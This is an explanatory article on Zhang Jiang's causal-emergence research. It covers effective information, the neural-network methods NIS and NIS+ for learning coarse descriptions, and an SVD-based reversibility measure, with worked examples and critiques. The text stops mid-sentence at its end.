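# Zhang Jiang's research on causal emergence

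## Effective information and the problem of choosing a coarse description

Causal emergence is the claim that a coarse description of a system can show stronger cause and effect than the detailed one. In the usual example, the molecules of a gas collide in ways that look random, yet a few short equations in pressure and temperature predict quite precisely how the gas as a whole behaves. The standard reply is that such equations are merely convenient. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, traces this reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that the micro level includes every detail, so it is causally complete and temperature has no causal effect of its own.

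Erik Hoel, then a doctoral student in neuroscience at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and two colleagues answered that argument quantitatively. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) computed a measure of causal strength called effective information (EI) for small model systems at several levels of detail. In some of these systems, EI peaked at a coarse level, even though the micro mechanisms completely determine the macro ones.

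The result depends on which coarse description the researcher chooses. Zhang Jiang, a professor of systems science at Beijing Normal University who publishes as Jiang Zhang, has worked on this problem with his group since 2021. One of their two methods trains neural networks to find the coarse description in data. The other needs no coarse description and uses the singular values of the system's table of probabilities.

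### States, transitions and coarse-graining

A micro-state is the state of a system in the detailed description, such as the position of every molecule or the on-off setting of every switch in a circuit. If the probabilities of the next micro-state depend only on the present one, a single table called the transition matrix describes the whole dynamics. It has one row for each present state and one column for each possible next state. Each entry is the probability of going from the row's state to the column's state in a single step, so every row adds up to 1.

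A coarse-graining is a rule that assigns every micro-state to a macro-state, discarding some of the distinctions between micro-states. Temperature is an example, since a vast number of molecular arrangements share one temperature. The macro-states have their own transition matrix, which can be computed without new facts about the system. For each macro-state, one picks one of its micro-states uniformly at random, lets the system take one step, and finds the probability that it lands in each macro-state.

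### Effective information

EI is based on an imagined experiment that sets a system to each of its *n* states equally often and lets it take one step. EI is the mutual information between the starting state and the next state, or how much knowing the first reveals about the second. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The experiment uses every state equally often because a system left to itself may spend nearly all its time in a handful of states, and EI would then depend on which states the system happens to occupy as well as on how it works. In their 2023 survey of the field, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues defend the uniform setting because it makes EI depend only on the transition matrix.

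Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, writes the same quantity as an average over the rows of the matrix:

EI = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ D(row *i* ‖ mean row)

The mean row is the average of all *n* rows, and it is the best forecast if all we know is that the starting state was random. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible next state, the calculation divides the state's probability in row *i* by its probability in the mean row, takes the base-2 logarithm, and multiplies the result by the probability in row *i*. D is the sum of these products. It is zero when row *i* is identical to the mean row, because knowing that the system started in that state doesn't change the forecast.

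With four states, EI ranges from 0 to 2 bits. It is 2 when each state leads with certainty to a successor that no other state leads to. It is 0 when every state leads to each of the four with probability 1/4. It is also 0 when all four states lead to the same one. That system is deterministic, but its starting state carries no information about the outcome.

Noise and convergence can each destroy EI, then, and Hoel splits the measure to keep them apart. Determinism is the average divergence of the rows from the uniform distribution, divided by log₂ *n* so that it lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when every state has one certain successor. Degeneracy is the divergence of the mean row from the uniform distribution, divided by the same amount, and it is high when many states lead to the same few. The two parts fit together as

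EI = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

In one of Hoel's four-state chains, two states lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, and the other two always lead to state 4. Determinism is 0.60 and degeneracy is 0.10. EI is the difference between them, 0.5, multiplied by log₂ 4, which is 2, so the chain has an EI of 1 bit.

### A system of four states

The simplest case of causal emergence in Yuan and colleagues' survey also has four states. Three of them move among themselves at random and the fourth stays put:

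| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1, so every entry in the mean row is 1/4. The first row has three entries of 1/3, so its divergence from the mean row is 3 × 1/3 × log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The second and third rows have the same divergence. The fourth row has a single entry of 1, so its divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. EI is the average of the four divergences, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

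Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro-state A and renaming state 4 as B gives a two-state system in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The mean row is (1/2, 1/2), and each row diverges from it by log₂ 2, so EI is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than the EI of the detailed description, and the difference is the measure of causal emergence.

Merging states discards distinctions but can still raise EI, because EI depends on determinism and degeneracy as well as the number of states. Here, merging halves log₂ *n*, from 2 to 1, which on its own would halve EI. But determinism more than doubles, from 0.41 to 1, while degeneracy stays at zero, so EI rises.

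A change of weights can also explain the macro description's higher score, and this affects how much we can conclude from the result. The macro experiment sets A and B equally often. Since setting A means choosing evenly among its three members, the micro-states have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. If the micro experiment uses these weights instead of equal ones, the micro description also scores exactly 1 bit. Hoel acknowledges the change of weights and likens a macro description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line's existing capacity. Philosophers have since objected that nothing in the system favours uniform weights over any others.

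Hoel's version of the example has eight states, seven of which shuffle at random. He gives its EI as 0.55 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-state description. As the shuffling group grows, the micro EI falls towards zero while the macro EI stays at 1 bit. The effect can also occur without noise. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs are on. The network is deterministic, but different states often lead to the same next state, which limits its EI to 2.43 bits. The best coarse-graining removes this convergence and raises EI to 3 bits.

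### What the 2013 theory left open

Most coarse-grainings do not raise effective information (EI). Yuan and colleagues give the example of a network of four on-off variables, A, B, C and D, with an EI of 1.15 bits. They combine A with B and C with D, so that each pair becomes a single on-off variable. EI rises to 1.55 bits under one rule for when a pair counts as on, but drops to 0.18 bits under another.

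Hoel chooses the coarse-graining with the highest EI. This criterion is reasonable, but the best coarse-graining can be hard to find. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and the sixteen states of the small network above can be grouped in more than ten billion. *Quantifying emergent complexity* points out that most possible descriptions are poor, even in small systems. In practice, researchers defined a set of candidates beforehand or restricted the search. Brennan Klein and Hoel restricted it for networks by looking only for good clusters of nodes, which required assuming that whatever flows through the network follows a random walk.

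Zhang and Liu (2022) tried to solve this search problem, among others, in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*. Another problem was that calculating EI requires a transition matrix for both the micro and macro descriptions. The inventor of a toy system can write down its matrix, but for a brain or a flock of birds there are only recordings. Estimating the matrix by counting transitions in a recording quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Twenty on-off variables have about a million states, which gives a matrix of about a trillion entries, and any real recording would leave nearly all of them empty. Zhang and Liu warn that counting can produce large bias on rare events, particularly with continuous data.

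Continuous data, such as voltages and positions, were difficult to handle because the original measure suits systems with a finite list of states. There is also no uniform distribution over an infinite line, so setting a continuous variable to all its values "equally often" requires choosing a range first, and that choice affects the score. Pavel Chvykov and Hoel had partly addressed the problem in 2020 with a version of EI for smooth functions plus a little random noise. In their test case, the continuous description scored higher when noise was low and a nearly discrete one scored higher when noise was strong, which Yuan and colleagues connect with the success of digital circuits over analogue ones. This version was a real advance, but calculating it still required the function to be known already.

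### Zhang and the Swarma reading group

Zhang came to the subject from complex networks, machine learning and computational social science. He also founded the Swarma Club, a Chinese community for interdisciplinary research on complex systems and artificial intelligence, and he and others used it to start a reading group on causal emergence. In their launch notice, 集智俱乐部's *因果涌现读书会启动*, the organisers said Hoel's theory improved on earlier work by recognising the importance of levels. The same system can have entirely different dynamics at different scales, they argued, and in some systems the macro level may produce causal arrows that go beyond the micro dynamics. They also complained that coarse-graining had long depended on the designer's skill, and that a badly designed scheme could miss the property being sought. They hoped that deep learning now made a general scheme possible.

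That is more or less the research programme that followed. Zhang opened the group on 14 August 2021 with a talk on emergence, causality and self-reference, and its first reference was the 2013 paper. The series continued three earlier ones on building models of complex systems automatically from data. Its reading list included both Hoel's papers and work that used neural networks for renormalisation, a physics technique for moving between scales. Participants paid a deposit of 299 yuan, which was refunded if they gave a talk or wrote up notes. Anyone who turned an idea for a research paper into a draft within two months of the group's end could earn a further reward.

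Zhang and Liu's preprint appeared in January 2022, five months after that first talk. In the same month, 集智俱乐部 announced an online lecture by Hoel for the group. 袁, 吕 and colleagues report in a Chinese digest of the survey that most of the thirteen journal articles from Swarma's research centre grew out of the community's reading groups. The timing and the reading list are both consistent with that account for Zhang's first paper on the subject.

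### Rival measures

Other researchers tried to avoid choosing a coarse-graining by abandoning EI. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists two families of such approaches in addition to Hoel's.

In 2020, Fernando Rosas and colleagues published a definition of causal emergence based on synergy, the information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. For example, the result of one fair coin toss gives no information about whether it matches a second, but the two results together determine the answer. Under this definition, a system is capable of causal emergence if its parts together hold synergistic information about their own future. The definition does not involve coarse-graining.

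But the full calculation becomes unmanageable as parts are added, so applied work mostly relies on a shortcut. Researchers take a macro feature, such as the centre of a flock, measure how well it predicts its own next value, and subtract how well each part alone predicts that value. A positive result is sufficient for emergence. But the user must supply the feature, which brings back the problem of choosing a coarse description. The calculation also subtracts shared information once for every part that has it. As a result, the test tends to come out negative in large systems even where emergence is present, as Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. Their new estimators add the excess back step by step. Yuan and colleagues also have reservations about the method because it relies on correlations in the data and does nothing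 equivalent to setting the system's state.

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed dynamical independence in 2021. They choose a coarse description by searching for macro variables whose past predicts their future so well that also knowing the micro-states would not improve the prediction.

### Why maximising EI is not enough

Zhang kept effective information (EI) as the quantity to maximize, but it is not enough to let a neural network propose a coarse-graining, fit the macro dynamics to the data, and adjust both until EI is as high as possible.

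Suppose the network settles on the rule that sends every micro-state to the number 1. The macro-state is then 1 at every moment, and the simplest dynamics that fits is "stay where you are", which predicts the next macro-state without error. The original discrete EI copes with this perfectly well. There is one macro-state, log₂ 1 is 0, and the description scores nothing. The continuous version goes wrong because it takes the fitted dynamics and imagines setting the macro variable anywhere in a range of length *L*, although no value except 1 ever occurs. For a "stay where you are" rule with a small random error of standard deviation ε, the formula in Yuan and colleagues' survey reduces to

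EI ≈ ln(*L* / (ε√(2πe)))

(in natural-logarithm units), and this grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero. The emptiest possible description gets the best possible score.

Zhang and Liu do not count this as causal emergence, because the coarse-graining itself has eliminated all the information. Less extreme rules have the same defect. A model of a weather station that kept only the station's altitude would predict its own macro-state perfectly but could not predict rain. So they added the condition that the next micro-state must be predictable from the macro-state to within a small error. The constant map cannot meet this condition, because a macro-state that is always 1 gives the same forecast whatever the system is doing.

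## Learning the coarse description from data

Zhang's first method for solving the search problem is the Neural Information Squeezer (NIS), a group of neural networks that learn a coarse-graining and its macro-dynamics together from recorded data. Zhang and Liu's 2022 version trained the networks only to predict the next micro-state and used effective information (EI) to choose the number of macro-variables. A successor, NIS+, uses EI in training.

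### How the Neural Information Squeezer works

The recording is a series of micro-states, each a list of *p* numbers. NIS reduces each list to a macro-state of *q* numbers, where *q* is smaller than *p*.

An encoder does this in two steps. First, an invertible neural network turns the *p* numbers into *p* new ones from which the originals can always be recovered. Zhang and Liu used an existing design, RealNVP, which splits the list into two parts. It scales and shifts the first part by amounts calculated from the second, then scales and shifts the second by amounts calculated from the new first part. Running the arithmetic backwards undoes both changes. The second step keeps *q* of the new numbers and discards the rest, so it is the only step that loses information.

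An ordinary neural network then predicts the next macro-state from the present one. The decoder runs the invertible network in reverse to turn this prediction into a micro-state. The reversed network needs *p* numbers as input, but the macro-state has only *q*, so NIS draws the other *p* − *q* at random from a normal distribution.

Zhang and Liu's first test uses a mass on a spring, which has a position and a velocity. Two sensors each report both, with equal and opposite errors, giving four micro-variables. Adding the two sensors' readings cancels the errors, so a good encoder would turn the four readings into two sums and two differences and keep only the sums.

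For each value of *q*, training adjusts the networks until the predicted micro-states match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Zhang and Liu then compare the trained models and choose the *q* with the highest causal emergence. In the spring test, causal emergence peaked at two macro-variables, the correct number, and NIS recovered the hidden motion, which an ordinary network with the same number of parameters failed to do. Without any hint of how to group the states, NIS also rediscovered Hoel's groupings for the eight-state chain, in which seven states shuffle at random, and for the network of four on-off variables. These tests are useful sanity checks, but the researchers knew every answer beforehand and had designed the spring's noise to cancel.

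The invertible network also makes the system easier to analyse. Zhang and Liu prove that the mutual information between successive macro-states equals that between the present micro-state and the predicted one. All the information that the prediction carries about the past passes through the *q* numbers of the macro-state.

The design borrows from physics, where researchers had already trained invertible networks to renormalise quantum fields and images. Zhang and Liu regard their encoder as performing a renormalisation and their decoder as generating plausible micro-states for a given macro-state. NIS also resembles causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, but Zhang and Liu distinguish the two by their aims. Causal representation learning tries to uncover hidden causal variables behind raw observations, while NIS looks for a good way to reduce the micro-dynamics.

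### Effective information for continuous variables

Comparing different values of *q* requires a version of EI for continuous variables. Zhang and Liu model the next state of each variable *i*, given the present state, as normally distributed around the trained network's prediction, with a standard deviation σᵢ estimated from the prediction errors. The imagined experiment sets each of the *n* variables uniformly at random between −*L* and *L*.

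EI is then the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the next state, minus the entropy that remains once we know the present state. The present state fills a box of volume (2*L*)ⁿ, so its entropy is *n* ln(2*L*). Near each point, the network multiplies volumes by |det *J*|, where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each input. If the noise is small compared with the box, the next state's entropy is about *n* ln(2*L*) + E[ln|det *J*|], where E is an average over the box.

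Once we know the present state, only the noise is left. The entropy of *n* independent Gaussian variables is (*n*/2)(1 + ln 2π) + Σ ln σᵢ, and subtracting it gives

EI ≈ *n* ln(2*L*) + E[ln|det *J*|] − (*n*/2)(1 + ln 2π) − Σ ln σᵢ

So EI is high when the dynamics spreads states apart and the prediction errors are small.

This formula is misprinted in Zhang and Liu's theorem, in both the preprint and the journal version, with σᵢ² in place of ln σᵢ². They derive the variance term correctly in an appendix to the preprint. The journal's formula for causal emergence includes the logarithm but omits the factor of ½ in front of it, which doubles the noise term.

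EI depends on the number of variables, which makes descriptions of different sizes hard to compare, and it grows without limit as *L* increases. Zhang and Liu address the first problem by dividing EI by the number of variables, *n*, to get the dimension-averaged EI. They address the second by subtracting the micro description's dimension-averaged EI from the macro description's, which cancels *L* because each contains one ln(2*L*) term.

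Averaging has a drawback, though. If the variables evolve independently, their total EI is the sum of their separate EIs, and the dimension-averaged EI is the mean. Dropping every variable except the one with the highest EI raises the mean, which would count as causal emergence even though no variables have been grouped. Only the requirement to predict the whole micro-state prevents this.

### Bringing EI into the training

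For a given *q*, NIS was trained only to reduce prediction error, not to maximise EI, which was used afterwards to compare the trained models. Several encoders might predict equally well but differ in EI, and NIS kept whichever one training reached. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with two additions to NIS, creating NIS+.

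When the present macro-state is set uniformly at random, its entropy is fixed. EI is this entropy minus the uncertainty about the present macro-state that remains when we know the next one, so EI rises as the present state becomes easier to recover from the next. NIS+ therefore adds a second network, *g*, which is used only during training and estimates the present macro-state from the next one. Training adjusts the encoder to make this estimate more accurate.

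The other addition is a set of weights, needed because a recording doesn't visit all macro-states equally often. Yang and colleagues estimate how densely the recorded macro-states cluster around each sample, and weight each sample by the inverse of that density, so rare states count for more. Training then minimises

Σ *w*(*x*ₜ) ‖*y*ₜ − *g*(*y*ₜ₊₁)‖ + λ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ₊₁‖

Here *x* is a recorded micro-state, x̂ is a predicted one, *y* is a macro-state, *w* is the weight, and λ sets how much the prediction error matters.

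Yang and colleagues state that this problem is equivalent to maximising EI under the prediction constraint. The proof in the supplement to an earlier preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), shows only that reducing the backward error raises a lower bound on EI, assuming Gaussian errors and enough training. Raising this bound is a sensible strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that EI reaches its maximum.

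### A change of units changes the score

*L* cancels only if the micro-variables and macro-variables have the same range. If a single macro-variable and its predicted next value are both multiplied by a constant *c*, the Jacobian stays the same because input and output scale together, but the error σ becomes *c*σ. The score therefore falls by ln *c*, which means it rises when *c* is less than 1. Writing a distance in metres instead of centimetres would add ln 100, or about 4.6 natural-log units, to the score without changing what the variable predicts.

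Multiplying *L* by *c* as well would restore the original score, but *L* no longer appears in the formula for causal emergence. The prediction constraint doesn't prevent this rescaling either, because the decoder can divide by *c* before it reconstructs the micro-state. The problem is arguably worse in NIS+. Its backward error is measured in the units of the macro-variable, so shrinking the variable also reduces the quantity that training minimises.

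Both papers partly fix the range of the macro-variables. In the 2022 paper, *L* is just a very large number. In the 2023 preprint, Yang and colleagues choose an *L* large enough for the box to contain every macro-state: 1 for their epidemic and brain models, and 100 for simulated birds and the Game of Life. The brain model also ends in a function that keeps predicted macro-states between −1 and 1. These choices limit how widely the macro-variables can spread but don't stop them from shrinking. Each value of *q* has its own encoder, which may settle on its own scale, so a peak at a particular *q* could partly reflect a difference in units. Publishing the spread of the macro-variables next to each score would show whether that happened.

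### Epidemics, birds and the Game of Life

The first NIS+ experiment uses the SIR model of an epidemic, which tracks the fractions of a population that are susceptible, infected, and recovered or dead. The fractions add up to 1, so two of them are enough to specify the true macro-state. Yang and colleagues copied each of these and added noise to get four micro-variables. They compared NIS+ with NIS, an ordinary neural network and a variational autoencoder (another network that compresses its input), all of roughly equal size. NIS+ and NIS both predicted ten steps ahead better than the other two.

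NIS+ had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed most of the training data in which less than a third of the population was susceptible, then tested the models in that range. They kept some data there because the density estimate needed it. According to the preprint, this was ten starting points, or about 70 of the 42,070 samples. The weights in NIS+ increase the influence of such rare samples. The result is still good, but it is better evidence that NIS+ uses scarce data efficiently than that it can predict cases absent from its training data.

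Yang and colleagues also varied the noise. Causal emergence was positive at low noise and rose slightly to a peak at a standard deviation of 0.01. It rose because, although both the macro and micro scores fell as noise increased, the micro score fell faster.

Beyond that noise level, the prediction error (the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the data) exceeded 0.3, the limit above which the authors consider their results unreliable. They chose this limit after noticing that the relation between error and noise changed markedly near 0.3, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb rather than an independent standard.

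The second experiment simulates 16 birds with the "boids" model, in which each bird steers by its neighbours. The researchers split the birds into two groups of eight that turn in different directions. Each bird has two position and two velocity coordinates, for a total of 64 micro-variables. Causal emergence peaked at eight macro-variables, four of which depended mainly on the first group and four on the second. One would hope for this result, since a flock's position and velocity also take four numbers. The predictions, decoded back into individual birds, followed the two flocks for 50 steps, most closely at the start.

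Two kinds of noise had opposite effects on causal emergence. When Yang and colleagues added errors to the observed positions and velocities, it rose for as long as the prediction error stayed below 0.3, which means the same flock scores higher when it is measured less accurately. When they made the birds turn at random, causal emergence fell. Their explanation is that coarse-graining can average out errors of observation but can't remove randomness from the rules of flight, and that random turning gradually breaks up the flocks. This is plausible, and the contrast between the two kinds of noise is probably the most informative result in the paper.

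The preprint also describes a test of NIS+ on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. NIS+ compressed each 3 × 3 block over two time steps into one number. Causal emergence was positive for eight arrangements of familiar patterns and absent for random ones. "Gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid, scored lowest of the eight because the random training data rarely contained them and the predictions were blurred. Training on examples with two gliders made the predictions clearer, even on a grid with three.

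### Brain scans of film viewers

The researchers had a fair idea of what NIS+ should find in the simulations, but not in the brain data. Yang and colleagues used functional MRI scans, which track brain activity over time, from 830 people who had watched the same film clip. They reduced roughly 140,000 measurements per scan to 100 brain regions, then trained NIS+ on scans from 800 people and tested it on the other 30.

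Causal emergence was highest with a single macro-variable, and the visual regions contributed most to it. The authors conclude that one number at each moment can represent the activity of the different brain areas during the film. But a model with 27 macro-variables predicted better, and its errors grew more slowly over successive steps, though its causal emergence was negative.

They suggest that the larger model was overfitting, meaning it had learned accidental features of its training data. This is an odd explanation, because overfitting normally makes predictions worse for new people, and these predictions were for the 30 people left out of training. It could be true in a weaker sense, since everyone watched the same clip and the larger model may have learned the clip's timing instead of anything general about brains. Another possible explanation is the division by dimension, because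 a single highly predictable visual signal can score higher than the average of 27 signals even when the 27 together carry more information about the brain.

For comparison, the researchers used scans of 50 people at rest. The peak for these scans came at seven macro-variables, and the researchers point out that the brain atlas they used also has seven subsystems. The match is weaker than it sounds because they tried only six sizes (52, 27, 14, 7, 3 and 1), and the preprint reports no one-to-one correspondence between the variables and the subsystems. The difference between film and rest is interesting, but the two groups also differed in size and came from different scanning studies.

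Repeating the film analysis with a second brain atlas again pointed to visual areas, but a version of the constant-map problem returned. With λ at its usual value of 1, training settled on a trivial solution in which the macro prediction was the same for every area, so the researchers had to lower λ to 0.5 for part of the training. The prediction constraint evidently needs some tuning to work.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the visual regions might form a "synergistic core", a set of areas that carry information jointly, but say that confirming this would require splitting the information into shared, unique and synergistic parts. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) presents a related method for dividing EI into unique and synergistic contributions.

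### Checks and later work

Yang and colleagues warn that too little training can lead to a false finding of emergence, and they recommend checking with other measures such as Rosas's. But in their bird and brain experiments, Rosas's shortcut gave only negative values, which neither confirm nor rule out emergence. They treat these results as a reason to prefer their own measure, which seems too quick because the shortcut's failure is not evidence that NIS+ is right.

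In *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025), the group later revised the definition of dimension-averaged EI for linear systems with Gaussian noise and extended the approach to models that neural networks have learned from data. They also acknowledge that the maximum causal emergence is difficult to find numerically from data, even after optimising the coarse-graining.

Zhang's group ran all the NIS and NIS+ experiments described here. The code and data are public, but no independent replication appears to have been published. The brain result most needs replication, preferably with the scale of the macro-variables held fixed.

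## Measuring emergence without choosing a coarse description

NIS+ has to train an encoder to determine whether a system shows causal emergence. Zhang's second method needs no encoder and computes the potential for emergence from the micro-level transition matrix alone. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which is based on how close a system's dynamics are to being reversible. The paper appeared in *npj Complexity* in January 2025.

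### Reversibility and singular values

Zhang and colleagues call a transition matrix dynamically reversible if it has an inverse that is also a transition matrix. Only permutation matrices, in which every state has one certain successor and no two states share a successor, meet this condition. If a state could lead to two different successors, the inverse would have to send both of them back to that state with certainty. The inverse would then have two identical rows, so it couldn't be inverted, but inverting it must give back the original matrix.

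Dynamical reversibility differs from the usual notion of reversibility, which means that a long recording of the system looks statistically the same when played backwards. The paper mistakenly states that the first implies the second. A system that cycles from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has a permutation matrix, so it is dynamically reversible, but its recording played backwards goes from 3 to 2 to 1.

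Few real systems have permutation matrices, so the method uses singular values to measure how close a matrix is to being one. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. A singular value of zero means that one step erases some distinction between starting states. In the four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows, so after one step it is impossible to tell which of them the system started in. Two of the four singular values are therefore zero, and the other two are 1. The number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, *r*.

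Approximate dynamical reversibility is the sum

Γ_α = σ₁^α + σ₂^α + … + σ_N^α

where the σᵢ are the singular values, *N* is the number of states and α lies between 0 and 2. As α approaches 0, every non-zero term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the rank, which falls when states converge. As α approaches 2, the sum approaches the total of all the squared entries of the matrix, which is largest when every row has a single 1. So low values of α emphasise non-degeneracy and high values emphasise determinism.

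Neither the sum of squares nor the rank would work alone. A matrix that sends all four states to the same successor has the maximum sum of squares, 4, although it erases all information about the past. A two-state matrix that keeps each state with probability 0.9 has full rank, although it is noisy. The researchers mostly use α = 1, written as Γ, which gives 2 out of a possible 4 for the first matrix and 1.8 out of a possible 2 for the second. Γ reaches its maximum, *N*, only for permutation matrices.

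### Clear and vague emergence

Zhang and colleagues say that clear causal emergence occurs when the rank is below the number of states. Its degree is

ΔΓ = Γ × (1/*r* − 1/*N*)

For the four-state example, Γ is 2, *r* is 2 and *N* is 4, so the degree is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5. The two-state macro description also has a Γ of 2, so the whole gain comes from averaging Γ over two states instead of four.

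This averaging causes problems in systems without causal emergence. The table shows the formula's results for the example and three other four-state systems, alongside the largest gain in effective information (EI) that any coarse-graining can achieve.

| System | Singular values | Γ | Degree of clear emergence | Largest gain in EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states shuffle, one stays put | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
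| Every state has its own certain successor | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Every state leads to all four at random | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Every state leads to the same one | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Pure noise scores 0.75, higher than the textbook case of causal emergence. That score equals the gain from merging all four states into one. This merge is the constant map again, and the new definition has no prediction condition to exclude it.

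Clear emergence is also fragile, because a little noise usually makes every singular value non-zero. For vague emergence, the researcher therefore picks a threshold ε and ignores the singular values at or below it. The degree of emergence is the average of the remaining values minus the average of all *N*. Zhang and colleagues recommend placing ε at a visible gap in the singular values. Dropping the smallest values raises the average, so every transition matrix except a permutation matrix has some threshold at which vague emergence occurs. A positive degree therefore means little without a clear gap.

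### How Γ compares with effective information

The case for the new measure rests largely on its agreement with EI. Like EI, log₂ Γ ranges from 0 to log₂ *N* and reaches the maximum only for permutation matrices. For α = 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that

log₂ Γ − log₂ *N* ≤ EI ≤ 2 log₂ Γ

The lower bound tells us nothing new, because Γ is never more than *N*, so the left side is never above zero, and we already know EI can't be negative. The upper bound is loose. Their simulations suggested a tighter one, EI ≤ log₂ Γ, which they left as a conjecture.

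The conjecture is true for α = 1, and it has a short proof that is not in their paper. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the entries of the matrix and *cⱼ* the sum of column *j*. Divide each column by √*cⱼ*, leaving out any columns of zeros. Multiplying the result by its own transpose gives a symmetric matrix with no negative entries whose rows add up to 1, so the largest singular value of the rescaled matrix is 1. The sum of a matrix's singular values is at least the sum of its entries multiplied by those of any such matrix, so Γ ≥ Σ *pᵢⱼ*²/√*cⱼ*. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and applying this to the sum gives

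log₂ Γ ≥ EI + ½ × log₂ *N* × degeneracy

Degeneracy is never negative, so EI never exceeds log₂ Γ.

The extra term also shows one difference between the measures. When every state leads to the same successor, EI is 0 but Γ is √*N*. The measures also differ for rows that are mixtures of other rows. For example, a row that is an even blend of two others differs from both and can contribute to EI, but it adds nothing to the rank.

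In simulations, Γ and EI rose together for permutation matrices blurred by varying amounts, matrices with repeated rows blurred in the same way, and random matrices with between 2 and 100 states. This is good evidence that Γ tracks EI for a given matrix, but weaker evidence about emergence, which is a difference between two descriptions. The table shows how far the difference in Γ can diverge from the difference in EI.

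### Tests on networks

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Boolean networks (networks of on-off variables) from Hoel's papers. The first network has four variables and therefore 16 states, but its matrix has only four non-zero singular values. Its degree of clear emergence is 0.75. After they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the matrix and renormalised the rows, no singular value was exactly zero, but four still stood out. A threshold of 0.2 separated these four from the rest and gave a degree of vague emergence of 0.69.

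The network of six logic gates has 64 states, eight non-zero singular values and a degree of 2.23. However, the average Γ per state rises from 0.32 in the micro description to 1.0 in the eight-state macro description, so the actual gain is 0.68. The formula gives a larger number because it divides the micro total, 20.39, by eight. This gives 2.55, although the average for a transition matrix cannot exceed 1. The degree is therefore not always a gain that coarse-graining can achieve.

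The agreement was better for a random walk on a network of 100 nodes in five communities. Nodes in the same community were linked with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1. The singular values had a gap after the fifth, and a threshold of 0.3 gave a degree of emergence of 0.56. Merging each community into one node raised the average Γ from 0.13 to 0.67, a gain of 0.54. The smaller network is therefore more efficient per state, although total Γ fell from 13.30 to 3.33.

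### Recovering a coarse description

A degree of emergence does not tell a researcher which states to merge. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that simply deleting the small singular values doesn't produce a macro description either. The remaining matrix can have negative entries and rows that don't add up to 1, so it may not be a transition matrix at all. The 2024 paper supplies a separate procedure:

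1. Decompose the transition matrix into its singular values and the directions that belong to them.
2. Choose a threshold and count the singular values above it, *r*.
3. Project each row onto the *r* leading directions, which reduces it from *N* numbers to *r*.
4. Sort the shortened rows into *r* groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group is a macro-state.
5. Weight each micro-state by how often the system visits it in the long run, add up the flow of probability between groups, and divide by each group's total to get the macro transition matrix.

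In the four-state example, the first three rows all shrink to (0.58, 0) and the fourth to (0, 1), so the first three states clearly belong together. The procedure reproduced nearly all of Hoel's groupings. In two networks it found macro descriptions with higher EI than his, 1.91 bits against 1.84 and 3.17 against 3.00. This was possible because it merges states freely, while Hoel merged variables. As a result, its macro-states may not correspond to any network of macro-variables.

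Grouping similar rows is closely related to lumpability. A grouping is lumpable if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Closure then holds, so coarse-graining a state and letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then coarse-graining. Maximising EI can lead to a grouping that violates closure. In a three-state example that Zhang and colleagues take from critics of Hoel's theory, merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.66 to 0.68 bits. But state 1 stays within the merged pair with probability 0.9 and state 2 with probability 0.8, so the macro description's single value of 0.85 is wrong for both.

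Zhang and colleagues' procedure doesn't guarantee closure for every grouping, although they claim it does. A macro-state has only one row, which can't match the rows of members that behave differently. Their proof inverts a matrix that isn't square. The weighting in step 5 does preserve the long-run frequency of each group and the flow between groups. Clustering similar rows makes approximate closure likely, which is useful but weaker than a guarantee.

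The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Without a coarse-graining, the measure is abstract and doesn't capture the usual idea of a whole that exceeds the sum of its parts. The method avoids the search for a coarse description, but it still needs the full transition matrix, which is as large and as difficult to estimate from data as before.

### Continuous systems

Two further papers replace the table of probabilities with an equation. In *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, published in *Entropy* in 2024, the next state is a matrix *A* times the present state, plus Gaussian noise. The paper still uses EI, but the simpler dynamics allow an exact answer. If a linear coarse-graining reduces *n* variables to *k*, the largest possible gain in dimension-averaged EI is

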